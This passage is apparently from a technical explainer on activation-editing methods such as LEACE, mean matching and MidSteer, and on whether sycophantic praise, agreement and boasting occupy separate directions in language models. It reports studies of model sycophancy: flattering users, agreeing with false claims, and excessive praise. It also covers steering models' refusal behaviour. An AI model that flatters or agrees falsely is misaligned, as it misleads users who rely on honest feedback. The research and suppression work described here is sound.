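Take activations with two uncorrelated coordinates, the first with variance 4 and the second with variance 1. Half of the replies are boastful, and $r$ = (1, 1), so the covariance with the label is (0.25, 0.25). Whitening halves the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, which turns the direction (1, 1) into (0.5, 1). Projecting out that direction and then undoing the whitening gives the LEACE matrix, shown beside the matrix for ordinary orthogonal projection:

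$$P_{\text{LEACE}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.8 \\ -0.2 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P_{\text{orth}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both matrices send (1, 1) to zero, so both remove all linear information about the label. For an activation that differs from the overall average by $(x_1, x_2)$, orthogonal projection measures the trait as $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$, while LEACE measures it as $0.2x_1 + 0.8x_2$, which puts most of the weight on the less variable coordinate.

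The LEACE measurement has variance 0.2² × 4 + 0.8² × 1 = 0.8. The squared length of $r$ is 2, so the expected squared change is 1.6. For orthogonal projection, the variance is 0.5² × 4 + 0.5² × 1 = 1.25 and the expected squared change is 2.5, so LEACE's expected squared change is 36% smaller.

LEACE moves activations less than orthogonal projection on average, but it can move an individual activation farther. With positions measured from the average activation, orthogonal projection moves (2, 1) to (0.5, −0.5), while LEACE moves it a shorter distance, to (0.8, −0.2). Orthogonal projection moves (−1, 2) to (−1.5, 1.5), while LEACE moves it almost three times as far, to (−2.4, 0.6).

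After LEACE, the two activations also have different amounts of $r$, 0.3 and −0.9 relative to the overall average, whereas orthogonal projection leaves both at exactly 0. LEACE makes the two groups' averages equal but lets individual activations vary around them. It therefore moves activations somewhat less, but unlike ACE, it doesn't set them to a fixed level of $r$.

To test whether smaller edits do less damage, Belrose and colleagues erased information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, at every layer of seven language models. They measured how well each model still predicted text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. LLaMA 7B scored 0.69 before the edit, 1.73 after LEACE and 3.24 after SAL, a method based on orthogonal projection. SAL's score is worse than the 2.90 from guessing tokens by their overall frequency alone. Erasing random directions instead had no measurable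 effect on LLaMA 7B. LEACE did less damage than SAL in all seven models, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of whitening, because this version of SAL also lacked the constant term that keeps activations centred on their average.

A small average change could still remove something important, because the objective treats all information alike. An operator who wants to remove overpraise may care especially about preserving correct feedback. SPLINCE, a variant that *Erasing the Wrong Thing* analyses, erases one label while preserving the covariance between activations and a second label, such as whether the feedback is correct.

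### Resetting to the overall average or the modest one

LEACE centres its edit on the average of all the replies, while ACE at $\alpha$ = 0 centres on the average of the modest ones. If a fraction $p$ of the replies in the data are boastful, the overall average is $\mu_- + p\,r$, which is level $p$ on ACE's scale. So when half of the replies are boastful, LEACE leaves both groups at an average level of 0.5, halfway between modest and boastful. When 90% are boastful, it leaves them at 0.9.

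This makes sense for erasure, where the aim is to make the groups indistinguishable and neither is preferred. But an operator trying to suppress boasting prefers replies that don't boast, and would not want the result to depend on how many boastful replies the dataset contains.

The reset point can be chosen separately from the measurement. An operator could apply LEACE and then subtract a further $p\,r$, which would bring the average level to 0. In the numerical example, this combination has an expected squared change of 2.1, compared with 3.0 for ACE at $\alpha$ = 0. Both figures include 0.5 for moving the average from the middle to the modest end.

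### Matching averages and spreads

Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, argue that erasure is the wrong goal for a trait such as toxicity. A model that can't distinguish toxic text from other text might even produce more of it. They instead look for the smallest affine edit that changes only the activations showing the trait, leaves the others alone, and gives both groups the same average. The solution, called mean matching, is a simple shift:

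$$v' = \begin{cases} v + \mu_- - \mu_+ & \text{if } v \text{ shows the trait} \\ v & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Mean matching is activation addition with $k$ = −1, applied only when the trait is present. In the earlier example of a boastful reply and a modest one, it changes the boastful activation from (6, 3) to (3, −1) and leaves the modest one at (1, 3).

The formula assumes that the operator knows which activations show the trait. During text generation, Singh and colleagues estimate this by checking whether an activation is closer to $\mu_+$ or $\mu_-$. On ACE's scale the dividing line is at level 0.5, so a reply at 0.49 stays where it is, while a slightly more boastful reply at 0.51 drops to −0.49.

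Knowing the labels makes a much smaller edit possible. EleutherAI derived a label-aware version of LEACE that moves each group to the overall average, $v' = v + (p - Z)\,r$. The table compares the edits in the example with variances 4 and 1:

| Edit | Needs each label | Average level afterwards | Expected squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection about the overall average | No | 0.5 | 2.5 |
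| LEACE | No | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| ACE, $\alpha$ = 0 | No | 0 | 3.0 |
| LEACE, then subtract $0.5r$ | No | 0 | 2.1 |
| Label-aware LEACE | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean matching | Yes | 0 | 1.0 |

The label-aware edit can make the concept easier to extract, because each shift depends on the label and so leaves nonlinear traces of it in the edited activations. In preliminary experiments, EleutherAI found that networks trained on edited activations were often better at extracting the concept than networks trained on the originals. The risk is smaller for a model whose weights stay fixed, since it cannot learn these traces.

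Mean matching leaves the spread of each group unchanged. Singh and colleagues therefore derive a second edit, which also gives the trait-present activations the same covariance matrix as the trait-absent ones:

$$v' = \mu_- + A\,(v - \mu_+), \qquad A = \Sigma_+^{-1/2}\left(\Sigma_+^{1/2}\,\Sigma_-\,\Sigma_+^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\Sigma_+^{-1/2}$$

Here $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$ are the covariance matrices of the two groups. In one dimension, $A$ is the modest group's standard deviation divided by the boastful group's. Suppose boastful replies have a mean level of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and modest ones have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. A boastful reply at level 1.6 then moves to 0.3, whereas mean matching would move it to 0.6.

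The derivation assumes that each group varies in every direction. With thousands of coordinates, this requires more replies per group than most trait datasets contain. If both groups follow a normal distribution, the edit makes their distributions identical and is the optimal transport map from one to the other. Otherwise, the edit matches only their averages and covariances.

Singh and colleagues first tested the edits on a bias problem, predicting people's professions from short biographies. With activations from Llama 2 7B, the rate at which the classifier identified professions correctly typically differed by 0.143 between men and women. Mean matching reduced this gap only to 0.139 and LEACE to 0.133. Matching both the mean and the covariance reduced it to 0.085, while overall accuracy fell only from 78.6% to 78.3%. Much of the usable information about gender evidently remained after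 the averages matched.

Singh and colleagues' test of text generation is closer to trait suppression. They sampled 25 continuations from GPT-2 Large for each of 10,000 prompts and recorded the highest toxicity score for each prompt. The average of these scores fell from 0.39 to 0.33 with mean matching and to 0.29 with covariance matching. The text also became less fluent. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a larger model, rose from 24.7 to 28.0 with mean matching and to 30.7 with covariance matching. DExperts, a more elaborate method, lowered toxicity to 0.21 with a perplexity of 27.2. Singh and colleagues suggest that their edits may have lost accuracy because they fitted the edits to the last token of complete sentences but applied them at every step of generation.

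### Replacing one concept with another

Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) connect LEACE to ordinary steering in *MidSteer*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML. They prove that projecting out the component along $r$ is equivalent to LEACE when the data are standardised, meaning that the activations average zero and vary equally and independently in every direction. This is because the formula for $w$ then reduces to a multiple of $r$. Real activations are far from standardised; for example, Jorgensen and colleagues found that they share a large offset.

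The paper's main subject is switching, where one concept takes the place of another. The simplest approach reverses the covariance with the label instead of setting it to zero, and the smallest edit that does this is LEACE-Switch:

$$v' = v - 2\,\beta(v)\,r$$

LEACE-Switch moves an activation that measured 1.2 above the average to 1.2 below it, and vice versa. Using it on boasting would therefore make boastful replies modest and modest replies boastful.

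MidSteer is meant to work in one direction only. It uses one label for the source concept, $Z_1$, and another for the target, $Z_2$, and requires the edited activations to covary with the source label as the original ones covaried with the target label. With $s_1 = \mathrm{Cov}(X, Z_1)$ and $s_2 = \mathrm{Cov}(X, Z_2)$, the smallest edit that achieves this is

$$v' = v + \beta_1(v)\,(s_2 - s_1), \qquad \beta_1(v) = \frac{s_1^\top \Sigma^{-1}(v - \mu)}{s_1^\top \Sigma^{-1} s_1}$$

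The edit measures how much of the source an activation contains, removes it, and adds the corresponding amount of the target. If the target label is constant, $s_2$ is zero and the formula becomes LEACE.

The difference is clearest with concrete objects. Gaintseva and colleagues switched horses to motorcycles in SDXL, an image generator, and scored how well each picture matched a word. Plain steering, LEACE-Switch and MidSteer all turned horses into motorcycles. But when the prompt asked for a motorcycle, plain steering and LEACE-Switch turned it into a horse, which lowered the motorcycle score from 70.7 to 52.9 and 53.3, respectively. With MidSteer, the score stayed at 70.7.

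For personality traits, this protection depends on how the researcher labels the data. If every reply counts as either boastful or modest, then $s_2 = -s_1$, and MidSteer's formula becomes the two-way switch. To avoid this, the dataset would need plenty of replies that are neither, such as plain factual answers. Even then, a modest reply stays in place only if its $\beta_1$ is close to zero.

### From toxicity to helpfulness

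Gaintseva and colleagues also tried switching toxicity to helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat. They edited the attention output of every layer and gave the model toxic prompts. A classifier scored the toxicity of the replies, and a reward model scored their helpfulness. For four other subjects (sarcasm, creativity, politeness and mathematics), a language model rated from 0 to 10 how relevant the replies remained to the subject.

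At strength 5, MidSteer reduced the toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 and kept the average score for unrelated concepts at 8.48, compared with 8.46 without editing. At the same strength, plain steering left toxicity at 0.380 and reduced the average score for unrelated concepts to 3.11. LEACE-Switch also preserved the unrelated concepts, but lowered toxicity only to 0.346.

Strength 5 does not mean the same thing for each method. For plain steering it multiplies the component along the direction by −4, while for MidSteer it makes the intended replacement five times as large. Plain steering's collapse to 3.11 is partly a result of the choice of strength 5, since it scored 8.45 at strength 3. But plain steering did not noticeably reduce toxicity at any of the five strengths, so MidSteer's advantage on this model doesn't depend on comparing them at strength 5.

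The more detailed results are less impressive. At strength 1, the setting the theory singles out, MidSteer's toxicity score was 0.388, slightly worse than with no edit. At strengths 2 to 5 the scores were 0.343, 0.309, 0.330 and 0.281, an uneven decline with changes of up to 0.05 from one strength to the next. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which scored 0.265 unedited, MidSteer's best result was 0.245, compared with 0.244 for LEACE-Switch and 0.239 for plain steering, although plain steering also removed much of the model's helpfulness. Differences this small could easily be noise.

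Helpfulness on Llama stayed at 0.117, so the edit suppressed the source concept without measurably adding the target concept. The score for unrelated concepts is also lenient, because a reply about mathematics can score well by staying on topic even if the mathematics is wrong.

### Why LEACE did not help with refusal

Given this theory, LEACE should have controlled refusal at least as well as ACE, but it often did worse in experiments by Marshall and colleagues. They call these experiments preliminary, so any explanation is a conjecture, but the mathematics and the other experiments make some explanations more plausible than others.

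ACE removes the component along the difference in means, which makes the two averages equal and so erases as much linear information about refusal as LEACE does. LEACE's only guaranteed advantage is that it changes the activations less. It is therefore unsurprising that LEACE did not improve on ACE, but the harm still needs explaining.

The different reset point is unlikely to cause poor standardisation, because adding a multiple of $r$ moves the refusal curves for harmful and harmless requests along the scale together, without pushing them apart.

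A better candidate is the variation that LEACE leaves along $r$. ACE gives every activation the same amount of $r$, whereas LEACE leaves the two activations in the numerical example at 0.3 and −0.9. If later layers respond to roughly the amount along $r$, as ACE's nearly standardised control of Llama 3 8B suggests, those two activations would lead to different refusal rates at the same setting.

LEACE can also make activations longer, which orthogonal projection never does to centred data. In the example, it changes (1, −1) to (1.6, −0.4), making it 17% longer. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer, activations in some models grew until the computation failed, and they fixed this by blending LEACE with orthogonal projection. This growth is a weaker explanation for the refusal results, because Marshall and colleagues edited a single layer, so it could not accumulate across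 layers.

Poor estimates of the covariance could do more damage. An activation with 4,096 coordinates has a covariance matrix with about 8.4 million distinct entries, whereas ACE needs only two averages. In Gaintseva and colleagues' tests on Llama 2 7B, results stabilized only at around 5,000 prompts, and they used 50,000 to be safe. These prompts need no trait labels, so an operator can collect them once for each model. Errors in the matrix can make the edit far larger than it should be, but they don't undo the erasure, since $w \cdot r$ equals 1 whatever $\Sigma$ is.

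The same thing can happen if the matrix is accurate for some tokens but the edit is applied to others. Marshall and colleagues computed their averages from last tokens but edited every token. Suppose the variances of 4 and 1 in the example hold for last tokens, but the second coordinate has a variance of 9 elsewhere. LEACE, fitted to the last tokens, makes the smallest edit there, but it relies mainly on the second coordinate. Its expected squared change on the other tokens is therefore 11.8, nearly twice the 6.5 for orthogonal projection.

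The evidence in LEACE's favour comes from different conditions. Gaintseva and colleagues tried to erase horses from Llama 2 7B's replies and scored each reply from 0 to 10 for how much it was about horses. At strength 1, where linear erasure should be complete, LEACE only lowered the score from 8.6 to 8.5, possibly because they edited attention outputs and the rest of the residual stream still carried the concept. At strength 3, LEACE lowered the score to 0.2, but the score for cows also fell, from 8.4 to 3.3. Plain projection did worse, with 1.5 for horses and 2.4 for cows. The difference was much larger on Qwen2.5-7B, where LEACE lowered the horse score to 0.6 and kept the cow score at 8.3, while plain projection left them at 3.6 and 5.1.

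However, plain projection in these tests measured activations from zero, as directional ablation does, while LEACE measured them from their average. Some of LEACE's advantage may therefore come from centring, which ACE already includes, rather than whitening. An experiment to separate the two effects would have to use the same reset point, layer and data for ACE and LEACE, and estimate the covariance from the kinds of token that the edit will change.

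## Whether praise, agreement and boasting have separate directions

When Gaintseva and colleagues removed mentions of horses from Llama 2 7B's replies, many mentions of cows disappeared too. Editing a personality trait can have a similar side effect. Lowering praise, for example, may also lower agreement, including agreement with true statements. The side effect depends partly on the angle between the two trait directions. Researchers have measured this angle for praise and several kinds of agreement, but there is much less evidence about boasting.

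### How an edit spills over

Let $r_p$ be the trait direction for praise and $r_a$ the one for agreement, both at the same layer. Adding $\delta$ copies of $r_p$ to an activation changes its praise level by $\delta$. It also changes the agreement level, by

$$\delta\,\frac{r_p \cdot r_a}{\|r_a\|^2} = \delta\,\cos\theta\,\frac{\|r_p\|}{\|r_a\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two directions, $\cos\theta$, is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. When the two directions have the same length, it equals the fraction of an edit to one trait that also applies to the other. Lowering praise by 1 therefore lowers agreement by 0.84 if the cosine is 0.84, and raises agreement by 0.11 if the cosine is −0.11.

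The operator can prevent the spillover by moving activations only along the part of $r_p$ that is perpendicular to $r_a$. But each step along that part lowers praise by less, so for the same reduction the activation has to travel farther, by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\cos^2\theta}}$$

At a cosine of 0.07, the extra distance is negligible. At 0.84 the activation moves 1.8 times as far, and at 0.99 about seven times as far, which risks much more damage to everything else it encodes. Traits with nearly parallel directions are therefore hard to edit separately, even if a classifier can tell them apart.

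### Praise, true agreement and false agreement

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer and colleagues compared sycophantic praise, sycophantic agreement (endorsing a false claim) and genuine agreement (endorsing a true one). They built nine datasets from templates. One has 8,000 examples of simple arithmetic. The other eight have about 4,000 examples each and cover which country a city is in, the meaning of Spanish words, which of two numbers is larger, and general claims.

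For each problem, the researchers independently varied whether the user's claim was correct and whether the reply praised the user, which helped keep agreement out of the praise direction. They introduced the user as a mathematics professor at the California Institute of Technology, so calling this person brilliant over a subtraction was clearly excessive.

The researchers counted the model as knowing an answer only if, under a neutral prompt, it assigned the correct answer at least 2.7 times the probability of the next most likely one and produced it in at least 40 of 50 sampled replies.

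They then tested how well each direction separated replies with a behaviour from replies without it. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random reply with the behaviour scores higher along the direction than a random reply without it, so 0.5 is chance. On arithmetic in Qwen3 30B, the AUROC for false and genuine agreement was only about 0.6 to 0.8 between layers 5 and 15, but exceeded 0.97 between layers 20 and 30. Praise was separable by layer 8.

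The cosines between the directions show the same development. The researchers found directions that hold across subjects by taking the main component shared by the nine datasets' directions. In layers 2 to 10 of Qwen3 30B, the directions for false and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. They began to diverge around layer 10, and by layer 25 the cosine had fallen to about 0.07. From layer 30 onwards, they moved moderately closer again. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both, with cosines below 0.2 at every layer.

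The early layers seem to encode only that the reply agrees with the user. In Llama 3.3 70B, a classifier using early layers correctly labelled 5,763 of 10,000 false agreements and labelled 4,213 as genuine. A classifier using late layers correctly labelled 9,251. Vennemeyer and colleagues found the same overall geometry in four other models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

False agreement differs from genuine agreement both in its attitude to the user and in stating something untrue, so the direction for false agreement may partly represent falsehood. The paper leaves open how this direction relates to honesty and deception. The separation is less ambiguous for praise, because the researchers added compliments to both true and false replies.

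### Most of the steering went upwards

A direction that separates two sets of replies does not necessarily affect what the model writes, so Vennemeyer and colleagues also tested the directions with activation addition. Steering Qwen3 30B along the false-agreement direction changed the rate of false agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the more affected of the other two behaviours changed by 1.0. Steering along the praise direction changed the rate of praise by 9.3 points and the more affected of the other behaviours by 0.4. The effects were less cleanly separated in Llama 3.1 8B, where the same two changes were 38.8 and 7.9 points.

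However, these tests mostly made the model more sycophantic. Because of the knowledge filter, Qwen3 30B began with almost no false agreement, so the researchers could only increase it. They also increased praise. In the main test, they lowered only genuine agreement, which an operator would normally want to keep.

The measure of praise was also narrow. The researchers made the model complete a sentence beginning "you are", and a classifier scored the adjective as negative, neutral or positive. An operator suppressing flattery would want the model to answer the question without commenting on the user, but the test gave it no opportunity to do so.

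The clearest attempt at lowering false agreement used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Before steering, Qwen3 30B agreed with the user's misinformation 49.8% of the time. Subtracting the false-agreement direction at layer 46, with a strength of 32 instead of the 4 used in the main test, reduced this only to 45.3%. Genuine agreement barely changed, from 6.2% to 6.0%, so the edit was selective.

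None of the paper's tables shows praise going down. The paper reports a selectivity of 14.3 for praise on TruthfulQA. Selectivity is the change in praise divided by the largest change in any other behaviour or by one percentage point, whichever is larger. The ratio uses the absolute size of the change, so it doesn't show whether praise rose or fell. In a test on longer, untemplated conversations, steering again pushed the model towards sycophancy. After steering along false agreement, the model stopped challenging the user's false assumption 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns earlier after steering along genuine agreement.

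According to the abstract, each behaviour can be "independently amplified or suppressed", but the published evidence for praise is about amplification. Amplifying praise shows that a direction can produce it, but not that the model's ordinary praise depends on that direction, which suppression requires.

### Yielding on facts and on opinions

Agreement itself may have more than one direction. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared models that give way on facts with models that give way on opinions. In the factual conversations, the user makes a false claim and the assistant corrects it. In the opinion conversations, the user states a strong opinion and the assistant takes a more neutral position. The user then pushes back with a phrase such as "That's plain wrong", and the model writes the next reply. A changed answer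 can be a justified update rather than sycophancy, as *BASIL* (2025) points out, but these phrases offer no new evidence.

The researchers used 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic conversations of each type for each model. GPT-5 labeled the conversations, and a human annotator agreed with 88% of the labels in a sample. In Gemma 3 12B, the factual and opinion directions had a cosine of 0.84 at the layer the researchers edited, but in Llama 3.1 8B the cosine was −0.11.

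Other tests showed the same contrast between Gemma and Llama. A linear classifier trained on factual sycophancy in Gemma scored an AUROC of 0.98 on facts and 0.91 on opinions. In Llama, the scores were 0.91 on facts and 0.61 on opinions. When Gemma was steered with the factual vector, its rate of opinion sycophancy varied by 82 points over the range of strengths tested, about as much as with the opinion vector. In Llama, the factual vector moved opinion sycophancy by only 19 points, compared with 59 for the opinion vector.

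This study provides better evidence about lowering a trait. The test conversations were balanced, so about half of Llama's replies would have been sycophantic without steering. A single vector made from both types of example reduced the rate to 11% on facts and 14% on opinions. Applying the two vectors separately, each at its own strength, reduced it to 9% and 7%. Baez and colleagues excluded settings where more than 10% of replies fitted neither label, which ruled out those that damaged the text most.

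Some of that improvement may come from having two strengths to adjust, since a search over more settings is more likely to find a low rate by chance. This could easily explain the two-point gain on facts. The gain on opinions is larger and is consistent with the geometry, because the two directions are nearly perpendicular in Llama and a single vector cannot align closely with both.

What the directions represent is less clear. In Gemma, a classifier that saw only the words of the reply scored 0.97 on facts and 0.91 on opinions, barely worse than the classifiers that used activations. One reason may be that Gemma's sycophantic replies use similar phrasing. In the published examples, its reply about the Nile begins "You are absolutely right to challenge me!", and its reply about museums begins "You're right to push back". This similarity could account for part of the 0.84. In Llama, the classifier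 that saw only words scored 0.88 on facts and 0.84 on opinions, which leaves somewhat more for the activations to explain.

### Three modes with a common axis

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided sycophancy by apparent motive. They gave Gemma 2 9B a warm persona that wants harmony, a charming one that seeks approval, an anxious one that avoids conflict, and a neutral one for comparison. The model responded to the same 948 situations under each persona. The researchers recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt and subtracted the neutral persona's activation for the same situation.

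A linear classifier could identify the mode perfectly from layer 14 onwards. The replies were much harder to tell apart. A language model that saw only the text, and had to choose between these four personas and an explicitly anti-sycophantic one, identified the right persona 57.8% of the time, where chance is 20%.

The personas were perfectly separable, but their directions were not perpendicular. At layer 18, the average shifts for the warm and anxious personas had a cosine of 0.87. The charming persona had a cosine of 0.75 with the warm one and 0.63 with the anxious one. The most closely aligned dimensions were nearly parallel across all three personas and accounted for about 40% of the variation in the shifts. Jain and colleagues interpret them as a shared sycophancy axis.

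Part of this overlap may come from the method. All three shifts start from the same neutral persona, so anything the sycophantic personas have in common appears in all three. If the shifts have equal length, and each is the sum of the same shared part and a part of its own, all perpendicular to one another, then the cosine between two shifts is the shared part's fraction of the squared length. A cosine of 0.75 would mean that the shared part makes up three quarters of each shift's squared length.

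The researchers also projected out the 32 main directions for each mode. The highest score was 0.063, on a scale where 1 means the directions carry all of the layer's causal effect and 0 means they matter no more than random ones. Adding the main directions to a neutral run could reproduce much of a mode's effect, especially for the charming persona, but removing them from a sycophantic run did little. The ablation covered only the last token of the prompt at one layer, and the persona's instructions remained in the context, so later layers could recover the persona through attention. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that an edit will suppress a trait just because its direction can produce it.

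A further test suggests that directions from personas may not suit ordinary conversations. The researchers wrote 80 scenarios with no persona, in which the situation created the pressure. A new classifier separated the three modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. But the scenarios for different modes described different circumstances, such as a vulnerable friend or a hostile colleague, so the classifier may have recognised these instead. The average directions from these scenarios had cosine similarities of only 0.08 to 0.12 with the persona directions.

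A classifier trained on the personas performed at chance (33.3%) on the new layer-18 activations, because the persona prompt had shifted every activation by the same large amount. Centring and rescaling each set separately raised the classifier's accuracy to 58.3% at layer 18 and 81.7% at layer 22. ACE has a similar weakness. If the operator estimates $\mu_-$ from replies under a persona prompt, the reset point may be wrong for conversations without one.

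### Do these findings conflict?

The table compares the cosines. Its last column applies the earlier formula, assuming that the two directions have the same length.

| Pair of directions | Study | Model | Cosine | Distance needed to change only one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False and genuine agreement, layers 2–10 | Vennemeyer and colleagues | Qwen3 30B | 0.99 | 7.1 times |
| False and genuine agreement, layer 25 | Vennemeyer and colleagues | Qwen3 30B | 0.07 | 1.0 times |
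| Praise and either kind of agreement | Vennemeyer and colleagues | Qwen3 30B | below 0.2 | 1.0 times |
| Yielding on facts and on opinions | Baez and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B | 0.84 | 1.8 times |
| Yielding on facts and on opinions | Baez and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | −0.11 | 1.0 times |
| Warm and anxious personas | Jain and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 0.87 | 2.0 times |
| Charming and anxious personas | Jain and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 0.63 | 1.3 times |

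Praise and agreement could have separate directions even though the three personas share an axis, because every persona did both. On a scale from 0 to 1, a language model scored the flattery in their replies at 0.82 for the charming persona, 0.68 for the warm one and 0.52 for the anxious one, compared with 0.14 for the neutral one. Agreement was between 0.90 and 0.95 for all three, compared with 0.39 for the neutral one. Since each persona mixes agreement and flattery, their directions should overlap even if the directions for agreement and flattery are perpendicular.

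The distinction between agreeing about facts and agreeing about opinions doesn't bear directly on praise, but it limits how far the other findings generalise. Vennemeyer and colleagues found similar geometry in every model they examined, whereas the relation between factual and opinion sycophancy depended on the model. An operator therefore can't assume that one agreement direction covers both kinds in a new model, and would need to measure the cosine between the two directions in that model.

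These results also explain why earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" with a single vector. If their examples combined flattery and agreement, the difference in means would overlap with both directions. Such a vector may be enough to reduce sycophancy in general, but it can't remove compliments without also changing the model's tendency to agree.

### When praise is excessive

In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer and colleagues begin calculating the excess by having a language model score the strength of the praise in each sentence. The model also labels the target of the praise as the person ("You're brilliant"), the process ("You thought through this carefully") or the outcome ("That's a strong argument"). They then add the scores for each target $t$ to get the observed praise $P_t$.

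The warranted praise depends on how far the user's contribution exceeds expectations:

$$W_t = a_t \cdot \mathrm{logistic}\big(b_t + c_t\,(V - E)\big)$$

$V$ is the quality of the contribution, from 0 to 1. For mathematics, it is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. $E$ is the score one would expect from that user. The logistic function is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so warranted praise rises with performance but has an upper limit. The final score is a weighted sum of the excesses:

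$$\sum_t \lambda_t \max(0,\ P_t - W_t)$$

The researchers fitted the constants to part of a set of 1,000 replies that they had labelled by hand.

Suppose a five-year-old and an engineer both solve an easy sum, so $V$ = 1, and take the invented constants $a$ = 2, $b$ = −2 and $c$ = 4. If $E$ is 0.1 for the child and 0.95 for the engineer, the warranted praise is 1.66 for the child and 0.28 for the engineer. A reply with 1.2 units of praise is then no more than is warranted for the child, but 0.92 more than is warranted for the engineer.

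On held-out replies, this measure separated excessive from acceptable praise with an AUROC of 0.919. The amount of praise alone scored 0.851, and GPT-5.4 judging the full conversation scored 0.700. The ranking was the same when using the two schoolteachers' labels, with 0.843 for the new measure and 0.758 for the amount of praise. Context therefore helps, but the amount of praise is already a fairly good guide.

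The researchers also classified praise by the quality it attributes to the user. The ranges cover Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

| Quality praised | Replies with such praise | Replies with such praise in excess |
|---|---|---|
| Insight, such as nuance or originality | 19.5–44.0% | 17.2–43.0% |
| Ability, such as intelligence or expertise | 8.1–15.0% | 5.6–12.1% |
| Achievement, such as completing a task | 13.0–22.9% | 4.2–5.0% |

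Praise for development, such as learning or growth, appeared in at most 2.1% of replies. Most excessive praise was for insight, and most was about what the user had written, such as "it's a strong, nuanced answer that most people would not arrive at naturally". The steering test for praise scored adjectives describing the person, so the evidence for a separate, steerable praise direction is strongest for this less common form of flattery.

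Adding "What do you think?" to the user's message raised the rate of excessive praise from 7.1% to 15.2% in GPT-5.4 and from 20.4% to 37.7% in Qwen3 30B. A dataset for estimating the direction should include requests for an opinion.

The models adjusted their praise only slightly to the user. On mathematics, chemistry and economics questions, between 55.4% and 60.0% of GPT-5.4's replies contained praise at every level of expected ability. This weakens the earlier case for subtracting a fixed amount of praise, which assumed that the model already praises the five-year-old more than the engineer and that subtraction would preserve the difference.

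In the tenth of cases where praise was least warranted, GPT-5.4 gave 0.43 units of praise on average when 0.04 were warranted. In the tenth where praise was most warranted, it gave 1.87 when 8.12 were warranted according to the measure. The 8.12 figure is weak evidence that the model praises good work too little. Excess praise is zero whenever the warranted amount is above the observed amount, so labels of excessive praise can't determine how far above it should be.

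An edit that targets only unearned praise would need a different direction from the 2025 one, which represents praise in general. A researcher could collect replies that use the same compliments, some deserved and some not, and take the difference in means between the two groups. The resulting direction might still reflect features of the user or the task, such as a simple question from an expert, but the comparison would at least test whether the model distinguishes unearned praise from praise in general.

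### What has been measured for boastfulness

The closest work on directions uses HEXACO, a model of human personality with six broad traits. One of them, Honesty-Humility, covers both flattery and self-importance. People who score low on it flatter others to get what they want, break rules for profit, pursue wealth and think highly of themselves. Modesty, one of its narrower components, is closer to the opposite of boasting, since people who score low on it see themselves as superior and entitled.

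Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, made a set of 200 contrasting examples for each of the six traits and another for sycophancy. In four small models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, they computed a difference-in-means direction for each set and compared the directions. The sycophancy direction was most similar to the one for extraversion. It was also notably similar to the one for Honesty-Humility, but had little or no similarity to those for openness, conscientiousness or emotionality. This work was preliminary. The researchers measured the angles between directions but did not test steering, and they had not yet built a separate dataset for modesty.

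The similarity to Honesty-Humility is hard to interpret. Jain and colleagues suggest that modesty may amplify sycophancy, which would make boasting and flattery partly opposed. But the definition of the trait puts both flattery and self-importance at the low end. They also propose a form of sycophancy that combines low modesty with high social confidence and patience, in which people flatter others to improve their own standing. Lowering flattery might also lower boasting in that case, but might raise it if the two are opposed. The published cosines don't show which is right, because the Honesty-Humility examples mix several kinds of behaviour.

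The study of three personas doesn't settle the question either. It defined the charming persona partly by low sincerity, another component of Honesty-Humility, and scored flattery of others but not self-praise. Flattery and boasting may be connected, since *BASIL* lists changes in self-presentation, flattery and conformity of opinion as common forms of ingratiation. But people can ingratiate themselves by seeming modest as well as impressive.

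None of these studies isolates a direction for boasting or tests whether an edit can reduce it. Researchers could adapt the design that separated praise from agreement. For the repaired spreadsheet formula, they could write four replies: one that praises the user, one that praises the model, one that praises both and one that praises neither. Subtracting the average activation for the two replies without self-praise from the average for the two with it would give a direction for self-praise. The cosine between that direction and the user-praise direction would predict how much editing one trait changes the other.

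The comparison would also test whether the existing praise direction is specific to praise of the user. It might represent enthusiastic evaluation of anyone, including the model itself, because the look-alike compliments that Vennemeyer and colleagues used as controls were all about the user or the user's question. A boasting dataset would need its own controls, such as "I checked the formula against all twelve rows", which gives useful information about the model's work without claiming that the model is exceptional.

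## Where and when to apply the edit

A researcher who has a direction for praise still has to choose the layer, the component within it, the tokens to edit, the strength of the edit, and whether to edit every activation or only those that show the trait strongly. Most experiments on sycophancy have used activation addition, so they provide more evidence about where and when to edit than about whether resetting the trait's level works better than adding to it.

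### The layer

The middle of the network is a sensible place to start. In early layers, the activations for false and genuine agreement barely differ, and an edit at the last layer comes too late to affect further processing. Between these extremes, researchers usually try many layers and keep the one that works best.

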